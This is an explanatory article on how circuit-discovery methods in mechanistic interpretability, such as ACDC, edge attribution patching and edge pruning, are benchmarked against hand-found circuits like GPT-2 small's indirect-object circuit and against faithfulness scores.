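# Benchmarks that test circuit-discovery methods against known mechanisms

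## Circuits, and the methods that search for them

A circuit is the small set of parts inside a trained neural network that produces one particular behaviour, and circuit discovery is the search for such sets. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers found the first circuits in language models through long series of manual experiments. Since 2023, much of the work has gone into discovery methods, which are algorithms that take a model and a task and return a circuit or an importance score for every connection in the model.

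A circuit-discovery method returns an answer whether or not there is anything to find. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) tried three methods on networks whose trained weights they had reset, and in some settings two of the three still made progress on their objective. Researchers therefore need benchmarks to check the circuits these methods return. Some benchmarks provide a model whose mechanism is already known, so researchers can compare a circuit with it. Others intervene on the network and measure whether the circuit can perform the task without the rest of the network.

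### The network as a graph

Most of the models in question are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer holds several attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and an MLP block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and takes the total so far as its input. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of component $i$ as

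$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} y_j\Big),$$

where $y_0$ is the embedded text and each $y_j$ is the output of an earlier component.

Circuit discovery is possible because the input to component $i$ is a sum with one term for every earlier component. A researcher can therefore change the term from component $j$ and leave the others alone. That term is the edge from $j$ to $i$. The components (nodes) and the edges between them make up the model's computational graph, and a circuit is a subset of that graph.

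Such graphs are large even for small models. GPT-2 small, the 117-million-parameter model on which most of this research began, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, which makes 158 nodes including the input and the output. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges. There are so many because each head has three separate inputs, the query, key and value, and every earlier component has an edge to each of them. The query and key determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. The heads of the last layer alone account for 5,184 edges. Bhaskar and colleagues count 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, which is about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small.

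The network does not determine this choice of graph. Researchers can also treat single neurons as nodes, or give every component a separate node for each token position, and a circuit at one level of detail may not resemble a circuit at another.

### Activation patching

In the indirect-object task, the most studied example in the field, a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". A competent model continues this one with "Mary". Researchers measure the behaviour with the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Hanna and colleagues report an average difference of 3.80 for GPT-2 small on sentences of this type.

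Activation patching locates the components behind that number by running the model three times. In the clean run, the model processes the original sentence. In the second run, it processes a counterfactual sentence that differs in the feature under study. For this task, researchers commonly replace the second "John" with a new name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave an apple to". Nothing in this sentence favours Mary over John, so the average logit difference falls to 0.03. The researcher stores every activation from this run. In the third run, the patched run, the model processes the original sentence again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the stored value and everything downstream is recomputed. If the logit difference drops from 3.80 to 2.30, the component carried information that accounts for 1.50 of the difference and is absent from the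 counterfactual sentence.

Patching a whole node sends the changed output to every later component, while patching a single edge sends it to only one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes two directions of patching, noising and denoising. Noising puts a counterfactual activation into the clean run to test whether a component is necessary. Denoising puts a clean activation into the counterfactual run to test whether restoring the component is sufficient.

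The components that patching identifies as important depend on the counterfactual input. GPT-2 computes each position from that position and the ones before it, so with the "Bob" sentence every activation before the changed name is identical in both runs, and patching it has no effect. If the researcher replaces all the names instead, those activations differ too, and other components turn up as important. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, treat the counterfactual as part of the task definition and fix it in advance for every example. That seems right, because two groups that use different counterfactuals are in effect looking for different circuits.

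### Ablation, and what to put in the gap

Ablating a component removes its contribution. Later components still need some input, so the component's activation has to be replaced with another value, and researchers disagree about which value to use. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Resampling ablation sets it to the value it takes on another input, which may be a random example from the dataset or the paired counterfactual input. When the counterfactual input is used, ablation is the same operation as activation patching.

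Zero is probably the worst of these replacement values for language models. A component's output may never normally be near zero, and later layers have not been trained to handle such a value, so zeroing the component can break the model even if the component is irrelevant to the task. Averages have the same problem to a lesser degree. Resampled values are at least ones that the component actually produces.

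*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two ways in which replacing a component's activation can hurt a model's performance. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried, which is what the researcher wants to measure. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement itself, when it carries information about a different input or clashes with the remaining activations. The paper's method, optimal ablation, uses gradient descent to find the constant replacement that does the least damage to the model's predictions. A constant holds no information about the input, so any harm beyond this minimum from another input-independent replacement must be spoofing. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the harm under optimal ablation for the median component was 11.1% of the harm under zero ablation, which implies that nearly nine tenths of the zero-ablation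 harm was spoofing. It was 17.7% of the harm under random resampling and 33.0% of the harm under mean ablation.

Replacing activations with those from the paired counterfactual disrupts the model less, because the two sentences share nearly all their words, but it also removes less information. A component that only signals that a person's name should come next behaves the same way on both sentences, so counterfactual ablation leaves its contribution intact and the component never enters the circuit. That omission is acceptable if the circuit is meant to explain how the model chooses Mary over John, but not if it is meant to explain how the model completes the sentence.

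### Testing edges one at a time

The most direct discovery method is exact edge patching. It patches every edge in turn and records the change in the metric. In the notation of Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, the score of edge $E$ is

$$\big|\,L(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(E = e_{\text{corr}})) - L(x_{\text{clean}})\,\big|,$$

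where $e_{\text{corr}}$ is the edge's activation on the counterfactual input and "do" marks an intervention. This costs one forward pass per edge for each example, or 32,491 passes in GPT-2 small. Syed and colleagues judged that too expensive for GPT-2 small and ran it only on a smaller model. Mueller and colleagues, who left out any method that needed more than a week, could not include it for their larger models.

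The scores are exact, but each measures the effect of patching a single edge while the rest of the network is intact. If two edges carry the same information and either is enough to produce the behaviour, patching one has no effect because the other is still there. Both edges therefore score zero, even though patching both at once destroys the behaviour.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), by Conmy and colleagues, partly avoids this because it tests each edge in the graph that remains after earlier removals. It needs a threshold $\tau$ and a measure of damage, usually the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The algorithm runs as follows.

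1. Let $H$ be the whole graph $G$, with its nodes in order from the output back to the input.
2. At the current node, take one incoming edge and remove it provisionally, which means replacing its activation with the counterfactual one. Call the result $H_{\text{new}}$.
3. Compute $D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H)$, the additional departure from the full model's predictions. If it is below $\tau$, make the removal permanent. Otherwise put the edge back.
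4. Go on to the next incoming edge, then to the next node, until no node remains. What is left of $H$ is the circuit.

Of the two interchangeable edges, ACDC removes the one it tests first and keeps the other, because the task now depends on it. The resulting circuit works but includes only one of the two edges, and the testing order determines which. Conmy and colleagues found that the order changed their results in one case. The threshold $\tau$ also has no natural value, so users run the algorithm at many thresholds and get circuits of different sizes. In one run on GPT-2 small, where the task was to complete a span of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier work had found by hand.

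Syed and colleagues write that the number of forward passes ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of nodes, but Bhaskar and colleagues write that it grows linearly with the number of edges. Bhaskar and colleagues are correct, because ACDC's loop visits each edge once. The number of passes grows roughly quadratically with the number of nodes, which is still prohibitive for a graph with 3.88 million edges.

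### Gradient approximations

Edge attribution patching, or EAP, replaces thousands of patched runs with one calculation. Backpropagation, the procedure that trains neural networks, yields the slope (gradient) of a loss with respect to every activation in the model at once. If the loss were a straight line between the clean and the counterfactual activation, the slope times the distance would give the effect of patching exactly. EAP assumes the straight line. For an edge from $u$ to $v$ the score is

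$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L,$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and the counterfactual input, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$, taken on the clean run. The loss is usually the negative of the task metric, so a positive score means that corrupting the edge should hurt performance. If an activation goes from 2 to 0 and the slope is −0.3, the score is (0 − 2) × (−0.3) = 0.6, a predicted rise in loss of 0.6. The whole graph takes two forward passes and one backward pass per example, however many edges it has.

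The approximation is crude. Syed and colleagues plotted EAP scores against exact patching effects in a small model and found only a weak relationship ($R^2 = 0.27$). They were surprised that EAP still matched published circuits better than ACDC did on two of their three tasks. Evidently, a method can estimate most effects inaccurately and still rank many of the right edges near the top.

EAP fails where the loss is flat. For example, a loss might fall by 1 as an activation rises from 0 to 1, then stay level. If the clean activation is 2 and the counterfactual one is 0, patching would raise the loss by 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP scores the edge at zero. With KL divergence as the loss, EAP scores every edge at zero, because on the unpatched clean run the model's divergence from itself is at its minimum of zero, where every gradient vanishes.

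EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced, takes the slope at several points between the two inputs and averages. The version called EAP-IG-inputs blends the embeddings of the two sentences, runs the model on each blend, and scores the edge as

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v},$$

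where $z$ and $z'$ without subscripts are the embeddings of the clean and the counterfactual sentence and $m$ is the number of steps. In the flat-slope example, and supposing for simplicity that the activation moves in step with the blend, five steps place it at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slope is −1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, the average is −0.4, and the score comes to 0.8. The true effect is 1. Hanna and colleagues settled on $m = 5$, which makes the method about five times as slow as EAP and still very cheap.

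EAP-IG-activations, a variant that Hanna and colleagues trace to work by Samuel Marks and others, blends a component's own activations and leaves the input text unchanged. Each layer needs separate runs, because changing an early layer changes what later layers receive. The number of passes is therefore the number of steps times the number of layers, which is on the order of 60 for GPT-2 small with five steps, compared with 5 for the inputs version. Hanna and colleagues found the two versions about equally good.

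The reason integrated gradients help is less clear than the derivation suggests. Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG with exact patching and found that EAP-IG did not consistently estimate the effects more accurately. Its ranking agreed better with exact patching only among the top 50 or so edges. They also tried averaging two gradients, one from the clean sentence and one from the counterfactual, and EAP-IG beat this on only one of six tasks. Most of the gain probably comes from adding a gradient at any second point.

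All these methods return scores, which researchers must then turn into a circuit. The simple way is to keep the $n$ highest-scoring edges, but some of these can be useless. If a node has no incoming edge in the circuit, it receives only counterfactual values, so keeping its outgoing edges has no effect. On a subject-verb agreement task, neither EAP's top 100 edges nor its top 200 contained a path from input to output, and no edges remained after Hanna and colleagues removed the useless ones. A greedy search avoids part of this problem by starting at the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into the circuit so far. Researchers must also choose whether to rank edges by signed score, which favours edges that help the task, or by absolute score, which also admits edges that hinder it.

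### Learned masks

A third family of methods finds circuits by training masks while the model's weights stay fixed. Each component or edge gets a mask value between 0 (ablated) and 1 (intact), and gradient descent adjusts these values to preserve the model's behaviour with as few non-zero masks as possible. Unlike EAP or exact patching, this accounts for many removals at once.

Cao, Sanh and Rush began this line of work with subnetwork probing, in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021). To test whether a pre-trained model already contained linguistic information such as parts of speech, they looked for a subnetwork that could supply it. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) gives the full objective, which is the average task loss of the masked model plus $\lambda$ times a penalty on non-zero masks. A larger $\lambda$ gives a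 smaller subnetwork.

The technical difficulty is that a count of non-zero masks has no useful gradient. The standard solution is to draw each mask at random from a distribution that training can shift. One draws $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

$$S = \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\tfrac{U}{1-U} + \theta\Big)\right), \qquad Z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,S - 0.1)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\beta$ is a fixed temperature and $\theta$ is the number that training adjusts. The second formula stretches $S$ to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and clips off both ends. As a result $Z$ has a real chance of being exactly 0 or exactly 1, and yet the probabilities change smoothly with $\theta$. After training, a threshold turns every mask into a plain yes or no.

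Conmy and colleagues adapted subnetwork probing to find circuits. They dropped the linguistic classifier, used KL divergence from the full model as the loss, and made a mask value of 0 substitute the counterfactual activation instead of zero. Their masks cover nodes, and the circuit includes every edge between two surviving nodes. Each value of $\lambda$ requires a complete training run, and they used 32 values for one comparison.

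Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, puts the masks on edges. The input to component $i$ becomes

$$\sum_{j<i} \big(z_{ji}\,y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\big),$$

where $z_{ji}$ is now the mask on the edge from $j$ to $i$ and $\tilde{y}_j$ is the output of $j$ on the counterfactual input. Two terms make up the loss: KL divergence from the full model, and a penalty that pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. Because every component now receives its own mixture, the model can no longer keep one running total and must store all earlier outputs separately, which takes a lot of memory. In exchange the number of runs does not grow with the number of edges. On a version of the indirect-object task with many sentence templates, Edge Pruning found circuits as faithful as those of the next-best method with 2.65 times fewer edges. Bhaskar and colleagues also spread the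 training over several GPUs and ran it on CodeLlama-13B, where it kept about 0.04% of the edges, or some 1,550.

Uniform gradient sampling (UGS), from Li and Janson, differs mainly in how it draws the masks. Each edge has a parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that it belongs to the circuit. As Mueller and colleagues describe the procedure, the mask is a random number between 0 and 1 with probability $w = \theta(1-\theta)$, exactly 1 with probability $\theta - w/2$, and exactly 0 otherwise. A quarter of the draws are fractional at $\theta = 0.5$, but only 9% are at $\theta = 0.9$. Partial ablations are therefore most frequent for the edges whose membership is most uncertain, and most draws leave an edge fully in or fully out, as in the final circuit. The loss again combines KL divergence with a sparsity penalty. Memory is the limit here too, because Mueller and colleagues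 could not fit UGS for their larger models on an 80-gigabyte GPU, even with one example at a time.

The comparisons also include head importance scoring, an older relative of EAP that ranks nodes by gradient, and information flow routes, which score an edge by how closely the sender's output resembles the receiver's total input. Scoring edges this way takes little compute, but it uses no counterfactual or intervention and gives no causal evidence. The number of methods keeps growing. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) collects thirteen algorithms in one software library, though seven of them had so far been run only on GPT-2 and the indirect-object task.

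### Grading a circuit against a reference

A benchmark can grade a method by comparing the edges it returns with a reference circuit, which is treated as the correct answer. Edges in the reference circuit count as true, and all other edges in the graph count as false. The true positive rate is the share of true edges that the method returns, and the false positive rate is the share of false edges that it returns. Precision is the share of returned edges that are true.

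Most methods have an adjustable setting, such as $\tau$ in ACDC or the number of top edges in EAP, and each value gives a different pair of rates. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all values gives the ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen true edge scores above a randomly chosen false one. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

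AUROC does not depend on any one threshold, but it can badly overstate how well a method performs when true edges are rare, as they nearly always are in circuit discovery. For example, a method might have a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% on a graph of 32,491 edges, 300 of them true. Both rates sound good, and a curve of two straight lines through that single point has an area of 0.925. But the method returns 270 true edges and about 1,610 false ones (5% of 32,191), so only about 14% of the 1,880 edges in its circuit are true.

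For precision to reach even 50% at the same true positive rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8%. That would raise AUROC by about 0.02.

The same two rates give much higher precision in a small graph. With 300 true edges among 1,000, a 5% false positive rate adds only 35 false edges, and precision is 89%. An AUROC from a small test model is therefore a poor guide to how clean a circuit the method would return from a large one, even if both rates carried over unchanged. Precision and recall (the true positive rate) together show the difference, and Hanna and colleagues plot both in their comparison with published circuits.

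Settings outside the search algorithm can also change the score. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the indirect-object task with KL divergence and got an AUROC of 0.869 when they ablated with counterfactual activations. With zero ablation it was 0.539, little better than chance. Omissions in the reference circuit can also distort the score, because a method is penalized for finding edges that the network uses but the reference leaves out.

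### Grading a circuit by intervention

Faithfulness needs no reference circuit. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, runs the model on the task, and checks how much of the behaviour is left. In the version of Hanna and colleagues, each node receives the current output of its senders along edges in the circuit and their counterfactual output along all other edges. They then rescale the result so that different tasks are comparable:

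$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'},$$

where $m$ is the circuit's score on the task metric, $b$ the full model's score on clean inputs and $b'$ its score on counterfactual ones. For the indirect-object task $b$ is 3.80 and $b'$ is 0.03, so a circuit that keeps a logit difference of 3.00 has a faithfulness of 2.97 / 3.77, or 0.79. Other researchers report the KL divergence between circuit and full model, where 0 is best. MIB scores faithfulness over a whole range of circuit sizes.

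A circuit's faithfulness has to be judged together with its size, because the full network is perfectly faithful to itself. A faithfulness of 0.9 is impressive for a circuit with 1% of the network's edges but worthless for one with 95%.

A circuit can overlap heavily with the known circuit and still be unfaithful. Hanna and colleagues tested this with EAP. They took its smallest circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the published indirect-object circuit, and its faithfulness was 0%. On the year-span task, the corresponding figure was 51%. A few missing edges can make a circuit unfaithful while barely lowering its overlap, because overlap counts every edge equally. In the subject-verb agreement task, for example, the edge from the input to the first MLP block is essential, but EAP missed it until the circuit had about a thousand edges.

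Faithfulness scores have all the problems of ablation, since they depend on what the researcher puts in place of the missing parts. Seth and colleagues cite evidence that changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. The score also depends on which parts stay intact. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that many studies keep all outgoing connections of any node in the circuit, which preserves many edges that the discovery method never selected and makes the circuit look better than it is.

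A good score also does not show that the circuit is complete. In the indirect-object task, some heads in GPT-2 small reduce the logit difference between the correct and incorrect answers. A circuit without them can reach a logit difference of, say, 4.50, above the full model's 3.80, for a faithfulness of 1.19. That is a success if the aim is strong performance from few parts, but an error if the aim is to describe what the network does. Hanna and colleagues select edges by absolute score to keep such heads in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC missed these heads entirely when it optimised the logit difference, and recovered them under KL divergence only at very small thresholds.

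## Circuits found by hand, used as the answer key

The first comparisons of discovery methods used as their reference a handful of published circuits that interpretability researchers had traced by hand in trained language models. They ran each algorithm on the same model and task and counted how many of the same edges it found. The usefulness of this test depends on how accurate the hand-traced circuits are.

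### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known reference circuit comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They explained how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" in the indirect-object task, and they worked backwards from the output. Their main tool was path patching, which replaces what a head sends along chosen paths, and only along those, with its value on a counterfactual sentence (here one with three unrelated names). They first looked for heads whose direct path to the output mattered, then for heads that influenced those heads, and so on. They ended with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the groups do the following:

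- Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the position just after it.
- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first one and record that the name has occurred before, and where.
- Induction heads also act at the second "John". They attend to the word after the first "John", which they locate with the information from the previous-token heads, and supply the same signal by another route.
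- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the last word. They pick up the signal from the second "John" and turn the attention of the name movers away from that name.
- Name-mover heads, also at the last word, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- Negative name-mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges against confident mistakes.
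- Backup name-mover heads take over the copying when researchers ablate the regular name movers.

The evidence is better for some groups of heads than for others. The three name movers passed a direct test of copying. When the researchers simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the duplicate-token and induction heads, Wang and colleagues list checks they skipped for lack of time. They also left every MLP block intact. Ablating any single MLP block after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them together destroyed the behaviour, so the later blocks contribute something the circuit does not describe.

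Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging such a circuit. $F(M)$ is the full model's average logit difference, which was 3.56 on their sentences, and $F(C)$ is the circuit's average logit difference with all other heads mean-ablated.

Faithfulness requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when both suffer the same damage. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

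$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. The backup heads show why this matters. When the researchers ablated all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. A circuit without backup heads would collapse under the same ablation, even if it had looked perfectly faithful before.

Minimality requires every node $v$ to matter in at least one situation. There must be some set $K$ of other nodes for which

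$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. Every head passed, but the bar was low, since some heads moved the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

The circuit fell short on completeness. Nobody can check all subsets of 26 heads, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups, and found only small discrepancies. A greedy search for the worst subset, however, found a discrepancy of 3.09, nearly as large as the behaviour itself. They also tested a simpler circuit with no backup or negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit, so it would have ranked higher on faithfulness alone despite being less complete.

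### Discovery as edge classification

Conmy and colleagues built a benchmark from published circuits, using them as the reference for edge classification. Besides the circuit for the indirect-object task, they used two others that researchers had worked out by hand. One was for the year-span task, known as Greater-Than. The other was for Docstring, a task in which a four-layer model without MLP blocks fills in the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

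The published circuits did not come as lists of edges, so Conmy and colleagues had to construct the lists, and the answer key partly reflects their choices. For the indirect-object task, they connected every head in one group to every head in another wherever the published diagram linked the two groups, and they added all connections between these heads and the MLP blocks. This produced 1,041 edges, about 3% of the graph. For Greater-Than, they left out many early connections in the original account because these would have made up more than half of the circuit, and arrived at 262 edges. The 37 Docstring edges were those the original researchers had thought most important but lacked the software to test.

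They compared ACDC, subnetwork probing and head importance scoring. With counterfactual ablation, Conmy and colleagues obtained these edge-level AUROCs:

| Task | Quantity the method optimises | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Indirect object | logit difference | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
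| Greater-Than | probability difference | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Docstring | logit difference | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |

ACDC ranks first on all three tasks under KL divergence. Under each task's own metric, it ranks last on two of them, and on Greater-Than it does worse than chance. It would be hard to name a best method from this table without choosing an objective, and the paper calls ACDC "not robust". The comparison also slightly favours ACDC, because the other two methods select whole nodes and so include edges that do nothing.

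Syed and colleagues, whose EAP beat ACDC on two of these three tasks, also looked at which edges EAP scored highly. On the indirect-object task, only six edges outside the published circuit received an EAP score beyond ±0.25. But the high scores belonged mostly to edges from the name movers and negative name movers, next to the output. Scores for edges from the duplicate-token, induction and S-inhibition heads were centred on zero. EAP was thus much better at finding the end of the mechanism than the earlier steps, a difference that a single AUROC does not show. On Docstring, Syed and colleagues also found that running EAP first and then ACDC on the surviving edges matched the published circuit better than EAP alone.

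Researchers still evaluate new methods this way. In *IBCircuit*, Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025) add learned amounts of noise to a model's components and keep those that tolerate the least noise. They first test whether the method recovers the published indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits. It beat the older methods on the indirect-object circuit but lost to ACDC on Greater-Than. They attribute the loss to Greater-Than having many acceptable answers, but the experiment cannot rule out an error in the reference circuit as the cause. They also measure faithfulness.

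Later accounts have also overstated the early results. An overview, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), credits ACDC with rediscovering the complete circuits for both tasks. ACDC found nine of the 26 heads in the run that Conmy and colleagues display for the indirect-object task. Its well-known Greater-Than run returned 68 edges, while the reference circuit has 262. These runs made no false discoveries, which is impressive, but they were far from complete.

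### Errors in the key

Conmy and colleagues expected the published circuits they used as the answer key to include superfluous edges and to miss important ones, and some of their results support this. At a low threshold, ACDC returned heads that Wang and colleagues had not documented. The benchmark counts these as false positives even if they belong in the circuit. On Docstring, ACDC found a head that the original researchers had left out of their main circuit and later added because it improved performance.

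The reference circuits also recover only part of the full model's performance. Conmy and colleagues' edge-level version of the indirect-object circuit had a logit difference of 3.24, against 4.11 for the full model. The Greater-Than circuit had a probability difference of 72%, against 84% for the full model, and the Docstring circuit on average scored a wrong name above the right one. Docstring also has the highest AUROC in the table, so ACDC scored best when reproducing a circuit that fails at its task.

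### Six choices behind a faithfulness score

The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for their circuit is itself the product of many decisions. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that together define an ablation:

1. how finely to divide the model, for example into whole heads or into neurons;
2. whether to ablate nodes, edges or entire paths from input to output;
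3. what value to put in place of the original activation;
4. whether to ablate at every token position or to spare the positions that the circuit specifies;
5. whether to corrupt a clean run or to restore clean activations in a counterfactual run;
6. whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

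Miller and colleagues next varied how they tested the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues had described connections between heads but had tested the circuit by ablating whole nodes. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated edges at the specified token positions, the median score rose well above 100%, even though this version of the test matches the original hypothesis best. Ablating at every position lowered the score. Using resample ablation instead of mean ablation also lowered it, although the difference was not statistically significant for edges. The order of the two names in the prompt also affected the score.

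The score also depended on the order of averaging. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took a percentage. An alternative is to compute a percentage for each prompt and average those. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. The first procedure gives 98%. The second averages 75% and 1,000% and gives 538%. On the real data, the second procedure also gave much higher scores, and a few individual prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit's logit difference matches the model's on average, but on many individual prompts it is much too high or much too low.

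Two other published circuits were just as sensitive to the ablation method. For the Docstring circuit, ablating edges with averages gave much better scores than ablating them with resampled values. For a circuit that Pythia-2.8B, a larger open model, uses to recall which sport an athlete plays, accuracy dropped to 0% under resampling. This is below the 33% expected from guessing among the three sports, because resampling brings in information about an athlete from another sport, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer. The researchers who found that circuit only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the 0% accuracy does not refute their finding.

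Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts defines a correct circuit only in combination with a choice of ablation. This undermines edge classification, because if the human researchers used mean ablation and the algorithm uses resampling, their circuits may differ without either being wrong. On two small compiled models where Conmy and colleagues had reported poor recovery, all three methods reached a perfect score once the answer key assumed the same ablation as the search, which suggests that the earlier scores understated how well the methods work.

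### Statistical tests of six circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the reference circuits have the properties that people expect of a circuit. It applies three strict tests to six circuits from the benchmark of Conmy and colleagues: the three above, two from compiled models, and an induction circuit, which a small model uses to continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text.

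The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. With the tolerance that Shi and colleagues chose, the circuit must outperform the model between 40% and 60% of the time. The independence test ablates the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's score still varies with the full model's score. If it does, some of the relevant information lies outside the circuit. The minimality test checks for unnecessary edges. It adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the new edges, and records how much the score changes. Repeating this thousands of times gives a distribution of score changes for irrelevant edges, and a circuit edge fails if the change from removing it does not stand out from that distribution.

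Both compiled circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and the Docstring circuit passed only minimality. The two circuits from GPT-2 small, indirect-object and Greater-Than, failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit, and about half from the Greater-Than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

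Some of these failures are weaker evidence against the circuits than they seem. A circuit that scored slightly below the full model on every input would fail the equivalence test. Most of the superfluous edges may also come from the conversion by Conmy and colleagues, who connected whole groups of heads to each other, rather than from the original research. The passes also call for caution, because a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data don't show a problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss one.

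The circuits did well on less strict tests. The indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. But with counterfactual ablation, ablating either circuit hurt performance more than ablating the entire model, which casts doubt on judging a circuit by the damage its removal causes. The effect disappeared with zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues suspect it was an artefact of the test data.

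### Overlap without faithfulness

Even if the answer key were perfect, a circuit could resemble the right one without working like it. Hanna and colleagues found that the circuits from EAP and EAP-IG both overlap heavily with reference circuits, but EAP-IG's are more faithful on several tasks. A benchmark based on node overlap would have rated the two methods about equal.

The simpler circuit that Wang and colleagues tested is the opposite case. It lacked two groups of heads but was more faithful than the full circuit, so neither overlap nor faithfulness can replace the other as a measure. Hanna and colleagues dropped overlap from their main comparison, which seems right for choosing between algorithms, but no one would have discovered the backup heads by measuring faithfulness.

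### The case for hand-found circuits

The best reason to keep these circuits is that models learned them in ordinary training and nobody designed them. The circuit in GPT-2 small contains backup heads that are inactive until other heads fail, and heads that work against the right answer. Someone writing a program to find the indirect object would have no reason to include either. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

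A method can work perfectly on a constructed model and still fail on a network like this one. With zero ablation, ACDC recovered both compiled circuits without error but did little better than chance on the indirect-object task.

Hand-found circuits have also supported at least one successful prediction. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating the other name too should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the share of prompts on which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence instead used John, the name already repeated, the share was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit, but the result is still a kind of evidence that an AUROC cannot provide.

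A published circuit is good evidence that certain components matter in a trained model, but poor evidence that the others do not. Missing the name mover heads is therefore a fault in a method, but a method that returns an undocumented head may have found something new.

### Grading research agents

Since about 2025, researchers have returned to using hand-found circuits as an answer key, now to grade language models that run interpretability experiments themselves. They check whether the model reaches the published conclusions. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and examined what could be concluded from its grades.

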